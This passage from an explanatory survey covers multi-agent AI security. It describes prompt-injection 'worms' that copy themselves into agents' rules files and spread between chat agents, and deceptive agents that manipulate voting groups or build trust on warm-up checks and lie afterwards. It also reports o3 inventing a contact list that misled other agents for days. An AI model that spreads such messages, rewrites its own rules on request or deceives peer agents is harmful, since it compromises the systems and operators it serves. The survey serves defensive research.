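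Zhang and colleagues projected that the infection would approach its peak among 40,000 OpenClaw agents in seven or eight cycles if every agent ran Minimax-M2.5. Even if operators cleaned half the infected agents in every cycle, between 37% and 58% would remain infected, depending on the model. The projection assumes that all agents are equally easy to infect and mix freely, so it is an illustration of how the infection could spread rather than a forecast.

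The laboratory success rate is a poor estimate of *p* outside the laboratory. It was measured on agents with default settings that could spend up to 24 turns talking to an infected agent. In a real chat, other messages compete for the agent's attention, people may notice a request to change its rules, and many agents run different software or stricter controls. Zhang and colleagues expect real spread to be slower for these reasons. Contacts also differ in how likely they are to spread the message. An agent that talks to the same five agents every day soon runs out of new ones to infect, and an agent that refused once may well refuse again.

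To see how much this matters, suppose that 30% of the agents contacted run vulnerable software and that 20% of those read the message. These figures are invented. With AgentWorm's overall success rate, the chance of infection per contact is:

```
0.30 x 0.20 x 0.63 = 0.038, or 3.8%
```

With five contacts, *R* for a single cycle is 0.19, so the message would die out if agents lost it after one cycle. But if operators clean only 5% of infected agents per cycle, an infection lasts 20 cycles on average. An agent that meets five new agents each cycle then causes an average of 3.8 infections, so the message still spreads, but much more slowly. A low chance of infection per contact is therefore reassuring only if infections are short.

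Evidence from a real network suggests that *R* has so far been low. Papadopoulos and colleagues examined an archive of 1.4 million posts from Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, running to March 2026. They found about 2,000 posts, by about 400 accounts, that tried to spread something like a mind virus. In nearly every case, a few accounts wrote most of the posts, and the other accounts stopped posting them soon after those few did. The one partial exception, a mock religion, may have spread partly through human users. The search began with keywords, so it could have missed subtler messages.

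The researchers also built a local imitation of Moltbook, where their selection process failed to produce a message that spread through posts alone. Agents were more suspicious of posts than of direct messages, and unrelated posts diluted the message. They got moderate spread on Gemini 3 Flash only by adding a conventional malicious script that overwrote the agent's `SOUL.md` directly.

### Cutting contacts, blocking persistence and warning the reader

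Cutting contacts lowers *c*, blocking persistence lowers *d*, and warning the reader lowers *p*. Zha and Wang compared the first two by changing permissions in one framework. The malicious text stayed in the infected agent but could not spread when messaging was switched off, and it could still spread but did not persist when file writing was switched off. They report only whether each stage was possible, not how often it happened.

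Few teams can switch off messaging, but they can limit which agents write to which. In the coding experiment, routing the message through a single teammate greatly reduced its spread. This result probably overstates the benefit, because the selection process had tuned the messages to a team where the infected agent could reach everyone.

The best evidence on persistence comes from Zhang and colleagues, who tested OpenClaw's own controls with four of their models. The sandbox runs an agent's tools in a temporary container and discards any changes to the rules file when the session ends. The command restrictions limit or disable the shell, the tool an agent uses to run commands on the computer.

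| Control | Message saved | Harmful action ran | Message passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79% | 71% | 76% |
| Command restrictions | 75% | 0% | 70% |
| Sandbox | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Command restrictions stopped AgentWorm's harmful action but hardly affected its spread, because OpenClaw writes files through a separate tool. The sandbox stopped AgentWorm completely. In April 2026, the researchers collected 104 OpenClaw configuration files from GitHub, and none of the 82 they could analyse enabled the sandbox. Those files included 14 from active deployments and 36 backups of configurations that people had used. Of the backups, 29 required a login to reach the agent, but a login doesn't block messages that arrive in a chat the agent has already joined. People who publish their settings may not be typical, but the result suggests that an optional sandbox protects few users.

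A sandbox discards legitimate changes to the rules file along with malicious ones. It also would not stop a message like the email in OpenAI's test, which copies itself within a single reply without using the file.

Zha and Wang's defence covers both cases. It labels any file that outside text may have influenced and refuses to load it into an agent that can take high-risk actions. It also blocks those actions after an agent has read untrusted text directly. Zha and Wang proved that the defence prevents persistent spread if the system checks every read and keeps the labels accurate. In tests on one framework, it blocked all their attacks. They say that ordinary work continued but give no completion rates. This gap matters because they count sending a message to an outside system as high-risk, so under a strict reading of the rule, an assistant that had read a customer's email could not answer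 it.

Warning the agents takes much less effort. Papadopoulos and colleagues added one paragraph to each target agent's `SOUL.md` to warn it that some agents carry self-spreading ideas and instruct it to refuse any request to do something and pass the request on. This stopped all four action messages from spreading in the paired experiment. In many cases, the warned agent also persuaded its infected partner to remove the message.

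The researchers then tested the warning against messages adapted to it. They ran the selection process for 15 generations on Claude Haiku 4.5, with more than 150 candidates, and the model writing the messages could see how the warned agents had responded. No message got past the first hop. This is better evidence than a test with fixed messages, but it covers only one model and one fairly simple attack method. The researchers say a more sophisticated message might get around the warning.

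Warnings did much less against AgentWorm. The strongest set of written rules that Zhang and colleagues tested, which told agents not to change their own files when others asked, reduced overall success from 65% to 37%. With skills, the attack still succeeded half the time. The two studies used different models and attacks, so they don't show which wording is better. One likely reason for the gap is that the rules tested against AgentWorm did not mention self-copying messages, as the other warning did. Another is that the malicious text could end up in the same trusted file as the rules, and agents often followed the more specific instruction. A warning is worth including because it is easy to add, but it works only if the model follows it.

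As with poisoned memory, a partial clean-up may not last, because agents still infected can reinfect the rest. Adding the warning during the clean-up would make reinfection less likely.

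## Deceptive agents and voting rules meant to withstand them

Self-copying messages spread by turning honest agents into carriers, but an attacker can also do damage with a single corrupt agent that lies to the others. An agent may be corrupt because of an injection, a backdoored model or a malicious supplier. A natural remedy is to give several agents the same question and let them debate or vote. This works well against scattered mistakes, but less well against deliberate deception or a mistake that all the agents share.

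### One corrupted agent among honest ones

*Benchmarking the Robustness of Agentic Systems to Adversarially-Induced Harmful Behaviors* (Nöther, Singla and Radanovic, 2025) measures how often a corrupted agent can get other agents to cause harm. Its benchmark, BAD-ACTS, has five small systems with simulated tools: a travel planner, a personal assistant, a financial newspaper, a software company and a debate. The corrupted agent keeps doing its normal job while trying to get another agent to perform one of 238 harmful actions, such as deleting files. The researchers left out cases in which the corrupted agent could perform the action itself.

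The overall attack success rate ranged from 40% with Qwen3 to 82% with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Each agent took a turn as the corrupted one, and an action counted as a success if any of them brought it about, so a company with one corrupted agent in a random position would face a lower rate. Larger models were often easier to manipulate than smaller ones from the same developer, with success rates of 76% for GPT-4.1 and 62% for GPT-4o mini. Rates also varied by system. Attacks on Qwen3 succeeded 13% of the time in the debate but 95% in the travel planner, where every agent can message every other.

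Nöther and colleagues also tested a guardian agent, which reads the messages between agents and stops the run if it detects an attack. It cut the attack success rate by 55% for the large Llama model but only 27% for GPT-4.1, so nearly three-quarters of the successful attacks on GPT-4.1 remained. The corrupted agents had no instructions for evading a guardian, and agents with such instructions would probably succeed more often.

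A corrupted agent can also spoil a group's answer without causing any harmful action. *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You* (Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic, 2025) studies a mixture of agents, in which three agents answer a question, three more read those answers and write improved ones, and a final model combines the results. On a benchmark of general questions, a judging model preferred the group's answers to those of a reference GPT-4 model 49.2% of the time. With one deceptive agent in the second layer, this fell to 37.9%, about the same as the final model achieved alone (38.1%).

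In a reading test, the final model could not see the passage and relied on six other agents. When all six had the whole passage, one deceptive agent reduced accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8%. In the worst case, with a different final model and the passage split among the agents, accuracy fell from 92.8% to 44.3%. Removing the deceptive agent and its part of the passage raised accuracy by 45 percentage points, so the deception did far more harm than losing that text.

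Deliberate deception also reduced accuracy much more than honest error. An agent that was given the wrong answer and argued for it lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 96.4%, while one that could also invent evidence and argue against the right answer lowered it to 87.8%.

The best defence on the reading test sorts the second layer's three responses into two groups by similarity of meaning and discards the smaller group. It raised worst-case accuracy from 44% to 82%. But if two of the three agents told the same lie, the defence would discard the honest response.

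### How a stubborn agent shifts a group

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*, explain such takeovers with the Friedkin-Johnsen model, which sociologists developed to describe how people change their opinions in a group. In each round, an agent's belief becomes a mixture of what it first thought, what it thinks now and what its neighbours think:

```
new belief = g x (initial belief)
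           + (1 - g) x [ a x (current belief)
                         + (1 - a) x (average of neighbours' beliefs) ]
```

Here *g* is the agent's attachment to its initial belief, and *a* is its resistance to changing its current one. The average gives more weight to neighbours that the agent trusts more.

Suppose five honest agents start with no belief in a false answer, and one attacker always expresses complete belief in it. Let *g* be 0.2 and *a* be 0.5, and let each agent give its neighbours equal weight. If the attacker is the hub of a star, the honest agents hear only from the attacker. After one round, their belief in the false answer is:

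```
0.2 x 0 + 0.8 x (0.5 x 0 + 0.5 x 1) = 0.40
```

Belief rises to 0.56 in the next round, then to 0.62, and settles at 0.67. In a full mesh, each honest agent also hears from four honest neighbours, and belief settles at only 0.29. If the attacker is at the edge of a star with an honest hub, belief settles at 0.21 in the hub and 0.14 in the other agents.

With these values, the attacker persuades the group only when it is the hub. If *g* were zero, the honest agents would eventually believe the false answer completely in all three arrangements, because nothing would pull them back towards their initial belief. A corrupted orchestrator is especially dangerous because it acts as a hub. Adding honest agents to a mesh dilutes the attacker's influence, but agents around a corrupt hub settle at 0.67 however many there are.

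To test the model, Abedini and colleagues had groups of agents discuss multiple-choice questions for ten rounds and report their beliefs as probabilities. They used six language models and 200 questions on common sense and tool choice. The equation explained 85% to 98% of the variation in the agents' beliefs. When fitted only to the first seven rounds, it still explained 77% to 97% of the variation in the last three. Predicting those last rounds is a fairly easy test, because beliefs usually settle within ten rounds.

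The ranking of the arrangements also matched the theory. In groups of six, an attacker at the hub switched honest agents from the right answer to a wrong one 65% of the time, compared with 33% in a mesh and 24% for an attacker at the edge. These figures happen to be close to those in the example above, but they measure how many agents changed their answer, not how strongly each one believed it.

Making every agent more stubborn protects the group but makes agreement harder. Abedini and colleagues therefore tried reducing trust in unreliable agents. The system's owner gives each agent ten warm-up questions with known answers and sets its trust score to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that gets 80% right scores 0.64. Each message then carries its sender's score, and agents are instructed to follow agents with high trust scores rather than the majority.

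An attacker can defeat this by answering the warm-up questions correctly and lying afterwards. The researchers' response was to keep updating the scores on a random 20% of later questions:

| Model | No defence | Warm-up, ordinary attacker | Warm-up, attacker that builds trust | Warm-up and later checks, attacker that builds trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3 14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
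| Qwen3 235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

Abedini and colleagues conclude that trust scores remain effective against an adaptive attacker if the checks continue. This conclusion is generous, since the attacker still did better than with no defence on three of the five models. A trust score helps any agent that earns it, including an attacker, so a fixed score can be worse than none. The later checks also require questions that have known answers but that the attacker cannot distinguish from real work.

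### Byzantine agreement

Computer scientists studied lying components long before language models existed. The standard problem is named after *The Byzantine Generals Problem*, a 1982 paper by Leslie Lamport, Robert Shostak and Marshall Pease. In this problem, some agents are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way, including telling different lies to different peers, and the honest agents don't know which agents are Byzantine.

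A solution must ensure that the group eventually decides and that its decision is valid, meaning that all honest agents make the same decision and the traitors have not dictated it. Either requirement is easy to meet alone, because a group can avoid invalid decisions by never deciding, or decide at once by ignoring validity.

Without signatures, three agents cannot meet both requirements if one of them may be a traitor. Suppose the orchestrator in the office system tells the database agent and the notification agent either to send the reminders or to hold them. The two agents then tell each other what they heard. The notification agent hears "send" from the orchestrator, but the database agent reports hearing "hold". There are two possible explanations:

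- The database agent is lying. The notification agent must then send the reminders, because a valid decision follows an honest orchestrator's order.
- The orchestrator is lying and gave the two agents different orders. The notification agent has received exactly the same messages as before, so it again decides to send. By the same reasoning, the database agent obeys the order it heard and decides to hold. Two honest agents have now made different decisions.

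Adding a fourth agent solves the problem. If the orchestrator is honest, each honest agent receives the true order from the orchestrator and from at least one colleague, and these two reports outvote one lie. If the orchestrator is the traitor, the other three agents are honest. They exchange the orders they received and take the majority of the same three reports, so they reach the same decision.

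The limit also applies to larger groups. If a method worked for six agents with two traitors, three agents could solve the three-agent problem by each playing the part of two of the six, but that problem has no solution. *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) states the general result that a group of *N* agents can guarantee agreement despite *B* traitors only if *N* is at least 3*B* + 1. This assumes that messages arrive on time, and a broken network makes agreement harder.

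Signatures remove this limit. The database agent could not misreport a signed order, and an orchestrator that signed two contradictory orders would expose itself. But neither signatures nor agreement makes an order correct. If all the honest agents start with the same wrong answer, a sound agreement method has to return that answer.

### Why six bad agents out of seven did not break the limit

The theorem guarantees that a suitable method exists, but language models talking among themselves may not find it. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents could agree on a whole number from 0 to 50. The agents had no reason to prefer one number to another. A run ended when two-thirds of them voted to stop, and failed if this had not happened after 50 rounds. The result was valid if all honest agents held the same number and one of them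 had started with it.

Without attackers, 41.6% of 600 runs ended in valid agreement. The rate was 67.4% for Qwen3-14B and 15.8% for Qwen3-8B, and larger groups did worse. Warning agents that traitors might be present reduced Qwen3-14B's rate from 75.4% to 59.1%. Ordinary code could solve this attacker-free version in one round by having every agent adopt the lowest number proposed.

The researchers then added one to four attackers to eight honest agents. Valid agreement became rarer, mostly because groups ran out of time, while agreement on an invalid number remained rare. The attackers had to send the same message to everyone, so they could not use the trick from the three-agent example. These groups therefore fail easily, but an operator can see the failure because no decision arrives.

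Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) seem to report the opposite in *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System*, where groups of seven often reached right answers with six "malicious" members, far beyond the classical limit of two. But those six were instances of GPT-3.5 Turbo trying to answer correctly, and the honest member ran on GPT-4o mini. For each task, the researchers chose ten questions that the stronger model tended to get right and the weaker one tended to get wrong.

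Many of the supposedly malicious agents answered correctly anyway. On the mathematics questions, with the seven agents arranged in a chain, 62.9% of first answers were correct, or about 4.4 out of seven. Even if the one honest agent was always correct, an average of at least 3.4 of the six malicious agents were too.

Zheng and colleagues also built a method that gives more weight to confident agents. In one version, a small classifier estimates an agent's confidence from the internal activity of its model. When every agent could see every other's answer, this version raised average accuracy from 14.3%, or one agent in seven, to 100%. However, the classifier needs access to the internal activity of every agent's model, which a traitor is unlikely to allow.

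These results do not overturn the theorem that, above a certain number of traitors, some strategy of theirs will defeat any method. A method's success against weak agents that try to help is not evidence that it would withstand the worst strategy. Berdoz and colleagues also measured whether agents agreed on an arbitrary number, while Zheng and colleagues measured whether they found the right answer to a question that each could work out alone. In the theorem, an honest agent has only the messages themselves to help it identify a lie.

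With self-reported confidence, the method relies heavily on agents being honest. In *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*, Lee, Yun and colleagues (2026) had one agent in seven, well within the classical limit, always claim full confidence in its poor answers. When every agent could see every other's answer, average accuracy fell from 69.0% to 14.3% on 30 common-sense questions and from 61.9% to zero on a set of competition mathematics problems.

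### Filtering extreme and unreliable messages

When agents need to agree on a number, each can discard the highest and lowest proposals before choosing its own. Suppose four honest agents propose 21, 23, 24 and 26, and a deceptive agent proposes 50. Discarding one number from each end leaves 23, 24 and 26. The deceptive agent can keep its number from being discarded only by staying within the range of the honest proposals, where it can do less harm.

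Anand and Pappas added this filter to groups of 15 honest agents running a small Llama model. With two attackers, the agents reached agreement in one of ten trials without the filter and in all ten with it. With no attackers, the filter raised agreement from 60% to 100% because it brought the proposals closer together. It also kept working beyond the theoretical limit, but the attackers in these trials pushed proposals towards the ends of the range, where the filter removes them. Anand and Pappas note that an attacker proposing numbers within the honest range could evade it.

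In many systems, each agent receives messages from only some of the others. W-MSR, a filter that LeBlanc and colleagues published in 2013, works under this restriction. *r-Robustness and (r,s)-Robustness of Circulant Graphs* (2017) describes how each agent discards up to *F* of the highest values above its own and up to *F* of the lowest values below it, then averages the rest. *F* is the largest number of traitors expected among the agent's neighbours.

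*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (2012) explains how filtering can stop a well-connected network from agreeing. Take two groups of four agents, in which each agent hears from everyone in its own group and one agent in the other. One group holds the value 0 and the other holds 10. If *F* is 1, every agent discards the only value that differs from its own, so no agent ever changes its value. This happens even though there are no traitors and splitting the network would require removing four agents.

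W-MSR is sure to work, without such deadlocks, if the network is (2*F* + 1)-robust. A network is *r*-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with *r* or more neighbours outside that group. An agent may discard up to 2*F* values, so (2*F* + 1)-robustness leaves at least one link through which new information can arrive. The example above is only 1-robust, because each agent has one neighbour in the other group. According to *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience of Networked Control Systems* (2022), 2*F*-robustness is not always enough.

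Written answers have no highest or lowest value to discard, so in the method that Lee and colleagues released in May 2026, each agent uses its own model to score its neighbours' answers and its own from 0 to 1. It discards up to *F* of the lowest-scoring answers that rank below its own, then revises its answer using the rest. Because the filter discards only low-scoring answers, the network needs to be only (*F* + 1)-robust.

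On the common-sense questions, where using self-reported confidence had caused accuracy to collapse, average accuracy with this method stayed at 69.5%. The comparison gives this method an advantage because the attacker relied mainly on a false confidence score, which the method ignores. A persuasive attacker like the one in Wolf and colleagues' study would target the method's scoring instead.

The network condition guarantees that a reliable agent keeps only answers that it scores at least as highly as the lowest-scoring answer from the reliable agents, including its own. Those scores may still be wrong. Lee and colleagues warn that an overconfident agent may discard correct answers and stay wrong.

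Discussion could lower the honest agents' accuracy even with the filter. In one test, four honest agents running GPT-5.6 solved every competition problem before they talked to three attackers. After the discussion, a majority of the honest agents was right on 93.3% of the problems with the filter, compared with 10.0% under the confidence-based method.

A group can also separate the agents that answer from those that judge. Jo and Park (2025) propose such a design in *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents*. Evaluators score each answer on five criteria, and the system combines their scores with a geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. For a single criterion, this is the ordinary median. If three honest evaluators give 78, 80 and 82 and two attackers give 0, the mean is 48 but the median is 78. The design relies on signed messages, bounded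 delays and an honest majority of evaluators.

### A vote among seven agents

The simplest safeguard is to collect separate answers and take the majority. Suppose seven agents each have an 80% chance of choosing the right one of two options. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least four are right is:

```
P(7 right) + P(6 right) + P(5 right) + P(4 right)
  = 0.210  +    0.367   +    0.275   +    0.115    = 0.967
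```

If two of the seven are attackers that always vote wrong, at least four of the five honest agents have to be right:

```
P(5 right) + P(4 right) = 0.328 + 0.410 = 0.737
```

The result depends on both the number of attackers and whether the agents make the same errors:

| Voters | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|
| Seven honest, independent errors | 97% |
| Six honest, one attacker, independent errors | 90% |
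| Five honest, two attackers, independent errors | 74% |
| Four honest, three attackers, independent errors | 41% |
| Seven honest, fully shared errors | 80% |

With two attackers, the vote is less reliable than one honest agent. If all seven agents make the same errors, the vote is only as reliable as one agent.

Real agents fall between independent and fully shared errors. *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026) gives a formula for the effective number of voters when *N* agents have an average correlation of *ρ* between their votes:

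```
effective voters = N / (1 + (N - 1) x ρ)
```

If the correlation between agents' errors is 0.4, seven agents are worth about two independent ones, and no number of agents is worth more than 2.5. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured an average correlation of 0.39 between the errors of nine language models used as judges, which makes them worth 2.2 independent voters. All nine were wrong at the same time on 5.1% of the items. If their errors had been independent, this would be expected on less than one item in the whole test.

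Agents that run on the same model share its backdoors and are likely to share its errors, but different models also make many of the same errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that errors were more strongly correlated between models with the same developer or underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. Using more accurate models may therefore make each vote more reliable but the votes less independent.

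In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. Shared errors probably explain only part of this gap, because the vote also counts weak models as much as strong ones.

Choosing models for their diversity makes wrong majority answers slightly less common. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) compared diverse groups of models with other groups of similar ability, and the diverse groups produced fewer wrong majority answers on all ten benchmarks. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, they produced 9.0 per 100 questions, compared with 9.9 for the other groups.

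Voting also works better when there are many possible wrong answers. If three of seven agents give the right answer and the other four each make a different mistake, the right answer has the most votes. Attackers can counter this by all giving the same wrong answer.

Agents that start out independent can lose their independence by talking to each other. *CONCAT* (2026) summarises experiments in which repeated wrong answers led models to abandon right ones, though models with confident first answers tended to resist. *LLMs Trust Their Own* (2026) recounts similar conformity in people, who went along with a unanimous wrong group about 32% of the time in Solomon Asch's 1951 experiments.

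*Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a discussion among seven agents in a densely connected network about whether a claim about spiders was true. Four started with the right answer, so an immediate vote would have been correct. After three rounds, the group had settled on the wrong answer, and one agent had gone from 63% confidence in the right answer to 80% confidence in the wrong one. Voting before any discussion avoids this, but agents then can't correct one another's mistakes.

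Agents that run on different models and vote separately can still make the same error if they all rely on the same false evidence. In the office system, seven agents could read the delivery note with the false claim that the sales manager agreed to a later payment date, and all vote to skip the reminder. If one agent checked the signed contract instead, its vote would be more reliable than the other six.

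## How one error spreads through the system and how it can be stopped

A false delivery note misleads the agents that read it, and their messages can then mislead agents that never saw it. A cascade occurs when a fault in one agent causes faults in others, which in turn cause more.

### Cascades of belief, action and load

In a cascade of belief, agents accept a false claim from one another and build on it. Reid and colleagues describe a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a group chat and files. In mid-2025, four agents were organising an event when one of them, OpenAI's o3, invented a contact list of 93 people. It asked Claude Sonnet to look up the list, which led Claude Sonnet to create an empty file with the list's name. The agents took the file as proof that the list existed. They searched for the list for four days, although people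 repeatedly told them it wasn't real, and each lost more than eight hours of work.

In a cascade of action, one agent's action leads others to act. Suppose the office system's notification agent sends a customer the same reminder twice. The customer's payment agent pays the bill twice, and a refund agent at the company sends the extra money to an old bank account. Correcting the duplicate reminder would not recover the money.

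In a cascade of load, agents overwhelm a resource they share. *With Great Capabilities Come Great Responsibilities* (Khoo, Foo and Lee, 2025) lists an agent that floods a database with repeated queries among the risks organisations should plan for. Retries make this worse. If the customer database slows down, and the orchestrator, the database agent and its harness each try three times, one request can turn into 27 queries. The extra queries slow the database further, so other agents' requests fail and those agents retry too.

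The three kinds can combine. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025), in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, warn that one mistake in a power grid run by AI agents could cause a widespread blackout. If an agent wrongly disconnected a line, for example, that line's power would shift to other lines, and the agents controlling those might disconnect them as well. This case is hypothetical. Researchers have mostly measured cascades of belief, so there is little evidence on how often the other two kinds occur.

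### A model of how a false claim spreads

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, a paper released in March, model a single false claim as it passes between agents. An agent has adopted the claim if its output states the claim or depends on it. Mentioning the claim in order to reject it doesn't count. The model has three main quantities:

- The adoption probability, *s*, is the chance that a given agent has adopted the claim by a given round.
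- The transmission rate, beta, is the chance that an agent that has adopted the claim passes it to a particular reader in one round.
- The recovery rate, delta, is the chance that an agent drops the claim in one round, because it forgets, corrects itself or checks another source.

An agent's adoption probability in the next round is:

```
(1 - delta) x s  +  (1 - s) x (chance that at least one
                               neighbour passes the claim on)
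```

Suppose beta is 0.3 and an agent receives messages from two other agents that have adopted the claim. The chance that neither passes it on is 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49, so the agent has a 51% chance of adopting it.

The claim's coverage is its average adoption probability across all agents. Xie and colleagues define false consensus as coverage that rises above a chosen level and stays there for several rounds.

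While few agents have adopted the claim, the equation simplifies. In the long run, each round multiplies the expected number of adopters by about:

```
1 - delta + beta x (spectral radius)
```

The claim therefore spreads at first if beta times the spectral radius is greater than delta. The ratio of this product to delta plays the same role as the reproduction number of a self-copying message.

The spectral radius measures how strongly a network's connections multiply a message. If every agent forwards each copy it receives to everyone who listens to it, and keeps none, the spectral radius is the factor by which the number of copies grows per round, averaged over many rounds. In a full mesh of five agents, each copy becomes four, so the radius is 4. In a two-way star of five, the hub sends a copy to each of the four outer agents, and each of them sends one back. The number of copies quadruples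 every two rounds, so it doubles per round on average and the radius is 2.

With a recovery rate of 0.4, the growth per round is:

| Network of five agents | Spectral radius | Growth when beta is 0.3 | Growth when beta is 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way star | 2 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 | 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.9 |
| Full mesh | 4 | 0.6 + 1.2 = 1.8 | 0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2 |

Halving the transmission rate makes the claim die out in the star but not in the mesh. At the lower rate, a star stays below the threshold with up to eight agents, and a mesh with at most three.

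The starting point also affects how far a claim spreads. With beta at 0.3, a claim that starts at the hub of the star has an expected 1.8 adopters after one round, counting 0.6 for the hub itself and 0.3 for each of the other four agents. A claim that starts at the edge has an expected 0.9.

### Where the growth rule fails

In a one-way chain, agents only pass work forward. Each copy of a message moves one step per round and disappears after the last agent, so the spectral radius is zero. According to the growth rule, no error can spread through such a chain, however high the transmission rate.

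But an error can easily travel through a whole chain. If beta is 0.9 and each of five agents works once, the error has a 0.9⁴, or about 66%, chance of reaching the last agent. The rule fails because it describes the long run, when every agent has dropped the claim and no later agent passes it back. A chain delivers its result well before then. For a chain, it makes more sense to calculate the chance that an error gets through every link.

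Xie and colleagues' own experiment includes this case. They draw their "layered" network as a one-way chain of five agents, which has a radius of zero, but the text they tracked still reached 92% coverage within five rounds.

That text was a random codeword rather than a false claim. The agents had no reason to doubt a meaningless codeword, and the fitted recovery rates were between 0 and 0.025. When recovery is this close to zero, almost any transmission rate exceeds the threshold in a network that contains a loop, so the rule can't separate risky designs from safe ones.

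The researchers also fitted the model to records of their attacks with meaningful false claims. Recovery was again at most 0.02, but the fit was much worse, with a typical error of about 17 percentage points in coverage. The closer fit in the codeword test is also weak evidence, because they fitted two rates to only four data points per network.

The transmission rate does not seem to be a fixed property of the agents. In the codeword test, it was 0.92 in the chain and 0.37 in the mesh, so a rate measured in one network may not apply to another. Xie and colleagues describe their risk measure as a heuristic for early analysis, not a calibrated predictor, which seems right. The model helps explain why connections, transmission and recovery matter, but an operator shouldn't use it to certify a design as safe.

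### What happened in six frameworks

To see how errors spread in practice, Xie and colleagues gave one agent an outdated but plausible notice about a change of data source. They placed it in the system instructions of the agent that starts the work, then counted how many agents came to rely on it. They tested six open-source frameworks with teams of three or four agents:

| Framework | Topology | Agents | Average final coverage |
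|---|---|---|---|
| LangChain | Chain | 4 | 89.2% |
| MetaGPT | Chain | 4 | 100% |
| CrewAI | Star | 4 | 100% |
| LangGraph | Star | 4 | 100% |
| AutoGen | Mesh | 3 | 100% |
| CAMEL | Mesh | 3 | 100% |

The teams included agents assigned to review the work, so having a reviewer did not reliably stop the error. However, in a three-agent team, only two more agents have to adopt the claim for it to reach the whole team. The notice was also in the place that agents trust most.

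A false claim inserted into an ordinary message without any supporting explanation did much less damage. It rarely reached the final result, and its highest success rate was 46.7%, for MetaGPT on mathematics problems. When the researchers presented the same kind of claim as company policy or as something an administrator had verified, the success rate rose to 85–100% in five frameworks and 32–52% in CrewAI. Presenting the claim as an urgent security fix had a similar effect.

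Agents in these tests therefore resisted most errors that were simply stated, but accepted ones that seemed authoritative. An honest mistake can seem authoritative in the same way. For example, if the office orchestrator misreads a delivery note and tells the notification agent to skip a customer, the notification agent receives the error as an instruction.

In LangGraph and CrewAI, the two star frameworks, an error that started at the hub reached every agent. An error that started at a worker reached an average of 9.7% of agents in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. The growth model would suggest a much smaller gap, with an error at the hub of a four-agent star causing only about 1.7 times as much early spread as one at a worker.

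One likely reason is that the model uses the same transmission rate in both directions, even though workers tend to treat the hub's messages as orders while the hub treats theirs as reports. Another is that LangGraph's hub decides which worker acts next, so a worker with the error may never get a turn. In a team of four, one worker adopting the error is already 25% coverage. If the researchers counted the worker they planted the error in, that worker must often have ignored it or never run.

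### When later agents correct the error

Errors can also shrink as agents pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade* (June 2026), Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten topics, such as DNA, black holes and the Roman Empire. Each agent received the question and all the earlier answers. The researchers scored each answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims, and the average score fell from 0.422 to 0.272 over three agents. They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected or weakened 54.6% of them and made 7.3% worse.

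Some of this improvement probably came from the choice of models. Each model's average score matches the average for one position in the chain, which implies that GPT-5.3 always answered first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama 3 70B third. The study therefore can't separate the benefit of a third agent from the benefit of using Llama. Revision still seems to help somewhat, because in a separate comparison a model that revised its own answers scored 0.371, against 0.418 for a single answer.

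Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 across the three agents. Later agents deleted or wrongly corrected 15.2% of the claims, so the error score fell partly because they removed material, some of it true.

This study and the six-framework tests seem to conflict because they used different kinds of error. An agent can use what it learned in training to correct a mistake about photosynthesis, but not to check whether a company has moved its data or a sales manager has agreed to a later payment date. In the spread model's terms, recovery is high when agents can check a claim and close to zero when they can't.

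Teams of agents can also reduce errors. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues at Google, December 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team across 260 combinations of model, design and benchmark. Teams in which an orchestrator or other agents checked the work made 22.7% fewer factual errors than single agents on average. Teams of independent agents, whose answers the system simply joined together, made 4.6% more. The models included GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which are no longer current.

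The study is better known for reporting that independent agents amplify errors 17.2 times, and teams with an orchestrator 4.4 times. These figures cannot be ratios of failure rates, because single agents already failed 53.4% of the tasks and even twice that rate would exceed 100%. *Biological Motifs for Agentic Control* (2026) shows more generally that if one faulty subtask ruins the result, *n* agents working on separate subtasks can raise the failure rate by at most a factor of *n*.

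The 17.2 and 4.4 figures are estimates of the extra computing work caused by coordination failures. For failed tasks, Kim and colleagues report ratios of about 1.1 to 1.3. Their average success rates imply that independent agents failed 1.18 times as often as single agents, while teams with an orchestrator failed about as often as single agents.

Having an orchestrator check the work also takes effort. Those teams needed 3.8 times as many turns as a single agent.

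### False consensus and late correction

The shared errors and conformity that make votes less reliable can also lock a team of agents into a false consensus. The position paper *Auditable Belief Updates as a Missing Safety Layer for LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Systems* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) adds that an attacker can manufacture agreement by repeating a claim through several accounts.

Even without an attacker, agents can agree on a claim that has little evidence behind it. In the AI Village, several agents treated the contact list as real, although the only evidence was one invented claim and one empty file. Li and colleagues propose recording the evidence and source for every change in what an agent treats as true. The system would then limit or reject weakly supported changes.

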